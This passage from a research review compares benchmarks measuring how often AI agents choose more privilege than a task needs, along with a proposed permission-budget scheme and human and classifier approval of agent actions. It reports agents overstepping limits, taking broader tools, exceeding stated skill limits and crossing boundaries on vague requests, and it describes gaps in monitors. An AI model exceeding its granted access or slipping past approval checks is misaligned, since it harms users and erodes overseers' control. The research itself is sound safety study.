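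Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged rate either. AgentAlign, one such method, cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4 to 10.5, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For a second model, the harm score fell from 41.9 to 6.7 while the over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since enrolling a student is harmless and a model has no reason to refuse.

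Training aimed at the choice itself did better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on 1,994 examples of good behaviour, then let them practise on other tasks with these rewards, before small adjustments for length and efficiency:

- 1 for finishing with narrow tools only
- 0.3 for trying all three narrow tools but not finishing with them alone
- −1 for using a stronger tool before trying all three
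- 0.1 otherwise

Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The final rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons at length before answering. On three tests of general ability, the models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores.

The practice tasks were new, but their narrow tools failed once and then worked, as in the test. A model could therefore learn that retrying always works. The results don't show what it would do if a narrow tool kept failing, when the right decision might be to use the stronger one or to stop. After training, Qwen3-8B still made an over-privileged choice in about 147 of the 544 scenarios.

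### Choosing a skill, then its tools

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests two decisions separately, using requests about email, online shopping and files. In the first, a model reads a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, then picks one. In the second, it receives a request, a skill, the full document explaining what the skill permits, and every tool in the skill's domain, then lists the tools it would use. There are 600 requests for the first decision and 1,543 for the second. The models do not see the privilege levels, and they get no instruction to keep privilege low when choosing a skill.

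A model fails if it chooses too much or gives no usable answer. Across ten models, the fail rate was 35.5–52.7% for skills and 45.2–66.6% for tools. The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Decision | Kind of request | Fail rates of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | makes the scope clear | 3.3–16.7% |
| **Skill** | suggests a wider scope than necessary | 75.3–87.3% |
| **Tools** | has a straightforward minimum | 4.5–50.9% |
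| **Tools** | is easier to meet with a broader tool | 75.0–97.8% |
| **Tools** | lies near the skill's stated limit | 71.1–96.0% |

Li and colleagues designed the broader tools to be tempting. A narrow tool may require the name of a folder or an account, while a broader one works without it. That is realistic, but some of the other choices they count as failures are debatable. If a user's wording suggests that they want a wider search, an agent may reasonably choose a wider skill.

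The scoring of tools is also stricter than the word "over-privilege" suggests, because any tool outside the reference set counts, whatever its level. Adding an unnecessary read-only tool is scored the same as adding a tool for deleting every file.

The fail rate counts both over-privileged choices and unusable answers, so it can rank the models differently from the over-privileged rate alone. GPT-5.4 had the highest fail rate for tools, 66.6%, but the lowest over-privileged rate of the ten models, 43.8%. The other 22.8 points were unusable answers. Of the usable answers it gave, 57% were over-privileged.

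Li and colleagues' figures imply that the models granted too little privilege in 17–29% of tool decisions, depending on the model. The paper counts these answers separately from exact matches and failures, so the fail rate leaves them out, and the range comes from subtracting the other categories. The figures therefore don't support the paper's description of the direction of failure as "always toward more privilege, never toward less".

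### Writing a policy before starting

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) instead have the model read a task and a description of the computer it will run on, then write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. It is unrelated to Sharma and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Programs check whether the task can succeed under the policy and whether an attack can.

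The models often left out access that the task needed and, in the same policies, granted access that the task didn't use or that exposed sensitive files. Making them more cautious would therefore reduce the excess access but block more of what the task needed. More reasoning time didn't help. It made each model more consistent in its own error, granting either too much access or too little.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether each entry is needed. On models that tended to grant too little access, this improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

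Scoring all this requires a reference policy, and there may be more than one. Xu points out that Yan and colleagues compare reading, writing and executing separately, but in the end choose the policy with the fewest permissions. They also acknowledge that agents can complete the same task in different ways, so the access a task needs may depend on which agent does it.

### One model, two very different rates

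All three studies found that current models can't be relied on to limit their own permissions. Their percentages measure different things, though:

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | which tool to call next | which skill, then which tools | which files to allow |
| **Too much** | a stronger tool while an untried narrow one remains | a higher-level skill, or any tool outside the reference set | access the task doesn't need |
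| **Too little** | impossible, as every tool is enough | possible, but not in the fail rate | possible, and can make the task fail |
| **What runs** | simulated calls | nothing | the task and an attack |

The same model can score very differently on different tests. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's over-privileged rate was 2.6% in Yang and colleagues' test and 56.0% in Li and colleagues' test of tool choice. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 17.5% and 61.2%. In the first test, one narrow tool was always enough and the descriptions were neutral. In the second, the model often had to combine several tools, broader tools required less information, and a single unnecessary tool made the whole answer count as over-privileged. A company can't take either figure as the rate at which its own agent will use too much privilege. It would need to test the agent with its own tools and the kinds of request its staff make.

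The studies support enforcing limits outside the agent. Li and colleagues gave models the skill's limits in plain language, and the models still often exceeded them, so a written limit in the model's input is weak protection by itself.

### Making authority costly to hold

A model could choose the lesser permission more easily if it knew what each option would give it. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme of leases and a budget, which they call "elastic least privilege", is meant to provide that information. For the coding assistant, its parts are:

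- **Baseline:** what the assistant always holds at no cost, here reading the issues of two public repositories.
- **Envelope:** the most it can get without a change of policy, here reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests (proposals to change the code).
- **Ceiling:** what no budget can buy, such as deleting a repository or combining the three properties in the Rule of Two.
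- **Lease:** the time limit on anything above the baseline, here at most 60 minutes for reading code and 20 for writing it.
- **Budget:** 600 units, which refill at five a minute and pay for whatever the assistant holds above the baseline.

The assistant sees the price before it asks, and what unused permissions are costing it. At any moment, the cost per minute is

*s* × Σ *h* · *w*,

where the sum covers every permission above the baseline. The weight *w* is, as before, one for reading, three for writing and nine for administering. The factor *h* makes a request more expensive if others came shortly before it. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has.

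The rule explains the prices given earlier for fixing a failing build, in this case in a public repository:

1. Public issues are untrusted text, which is one of the three properties in the Rule of Two. So *φ* = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5. Reading the code has a weight of one and costs 1.5 units a minute.
2. Six minutes later, the assistant asks to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *φ* = 2/3 and *s* = 3. Reading and writing together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12.
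3. The earlier request raises *h* for the new one to 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. The cost is therefore 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.

The second step also doubles the amount of the budget used by the reading permission that the assistant already holds. A dangerous combination therefore uses more of the budget than its parts would separately, even when the assistant requests them one at a time. If the assistant had also read private code in that session, it would have all three properties, and the ceiling would block the write however much of the budget was left.

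The budget limits how much access an agent can hold, even if planted text controls it. Starting from a full budget, the assistant can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more. With *s* = 3, and ignoring the surcharge for repeated requests, that is enough to read five private repositories throughout the hour. But copying a secret takes seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

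The penalty can fail to reflect differences that count in Yang and colleagues' test. Enrolling a student through her adviser and forcing the entry both write to the same record. Unless an administrator puts forced entry in a separate class, both would carry the same penalty, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer going through the adviser, which keeps the checks in place.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested elastic least privilege on a real agent. They propose comparing four conditions on ToolPrivBench and AgentDojo: no price, an instruction to prefer lesser permissions, a visible price without enforcement, and a visible price with an enforced budget. This would show whether seeing the price changes an agent's choices or only the enforced budget does.

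Evidence is mixed on whether models act more cautiously when shown the scope or potential damage of their choices. Xu asked six models to choose among minimal grants. When the models saw only the grants' names, they picked the narrowest grant, the one with the fewest operations, in 54.6% of 588 decisions. When they also saw how many operations each grant authorised, the share rose to 79.9%. Three models then chose the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, and the other three 53.1–76.5% of the time. However, none of the six had work to finish or failing tools to deal with. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents with incomplete requests and found that cues about how much damage an action could do barely reduced their tendency to act.

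### Asking a person

The alternative is to let a person decide, which the elastic scheme also does when a permitted request exceeds the budget. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate can result from people clicking without reading or from most requests being fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user refuses those 20 and 50 others that seem unnecessary, and so approves 93%. A careless user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the harmful requests. Telling these users apart requires the approval rate for requests that someone has independently judged to be harmful or excessive.

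At a 93% approval rate, each prompt interrupts the user for a small chance of stopping the agent. Users might approve a different share of rare, specific questions about large payments or private code.

A prompt may also omit information the user needs. A user who wants a student enrolled will probably agree when asked whether the agent may force the enrolment, but the question does not mention that the registrar's tool would do the same job. Approval can therefore show that the user wants the result without showing that the permission was necessary.

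Prompts to the user also help only if something triggers them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents given incomplete requests mostly guessed instead of failing, and 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. A monitor can force a question when a call exceeds the policy, but not when a vague request leads the agent to the wrong file within its permissions.

Anthropic responded to the 93% approval rate by letting model-based classifiers make many of the approval decisions. Its two-stage classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 "overeager" actions that people had selected for the test. Because the actions were selected, the 17% doesn't measure how often the classifier would miss one in ordinary use. It also doesn't show whether users would have caught more, since the 93% came from different requests.
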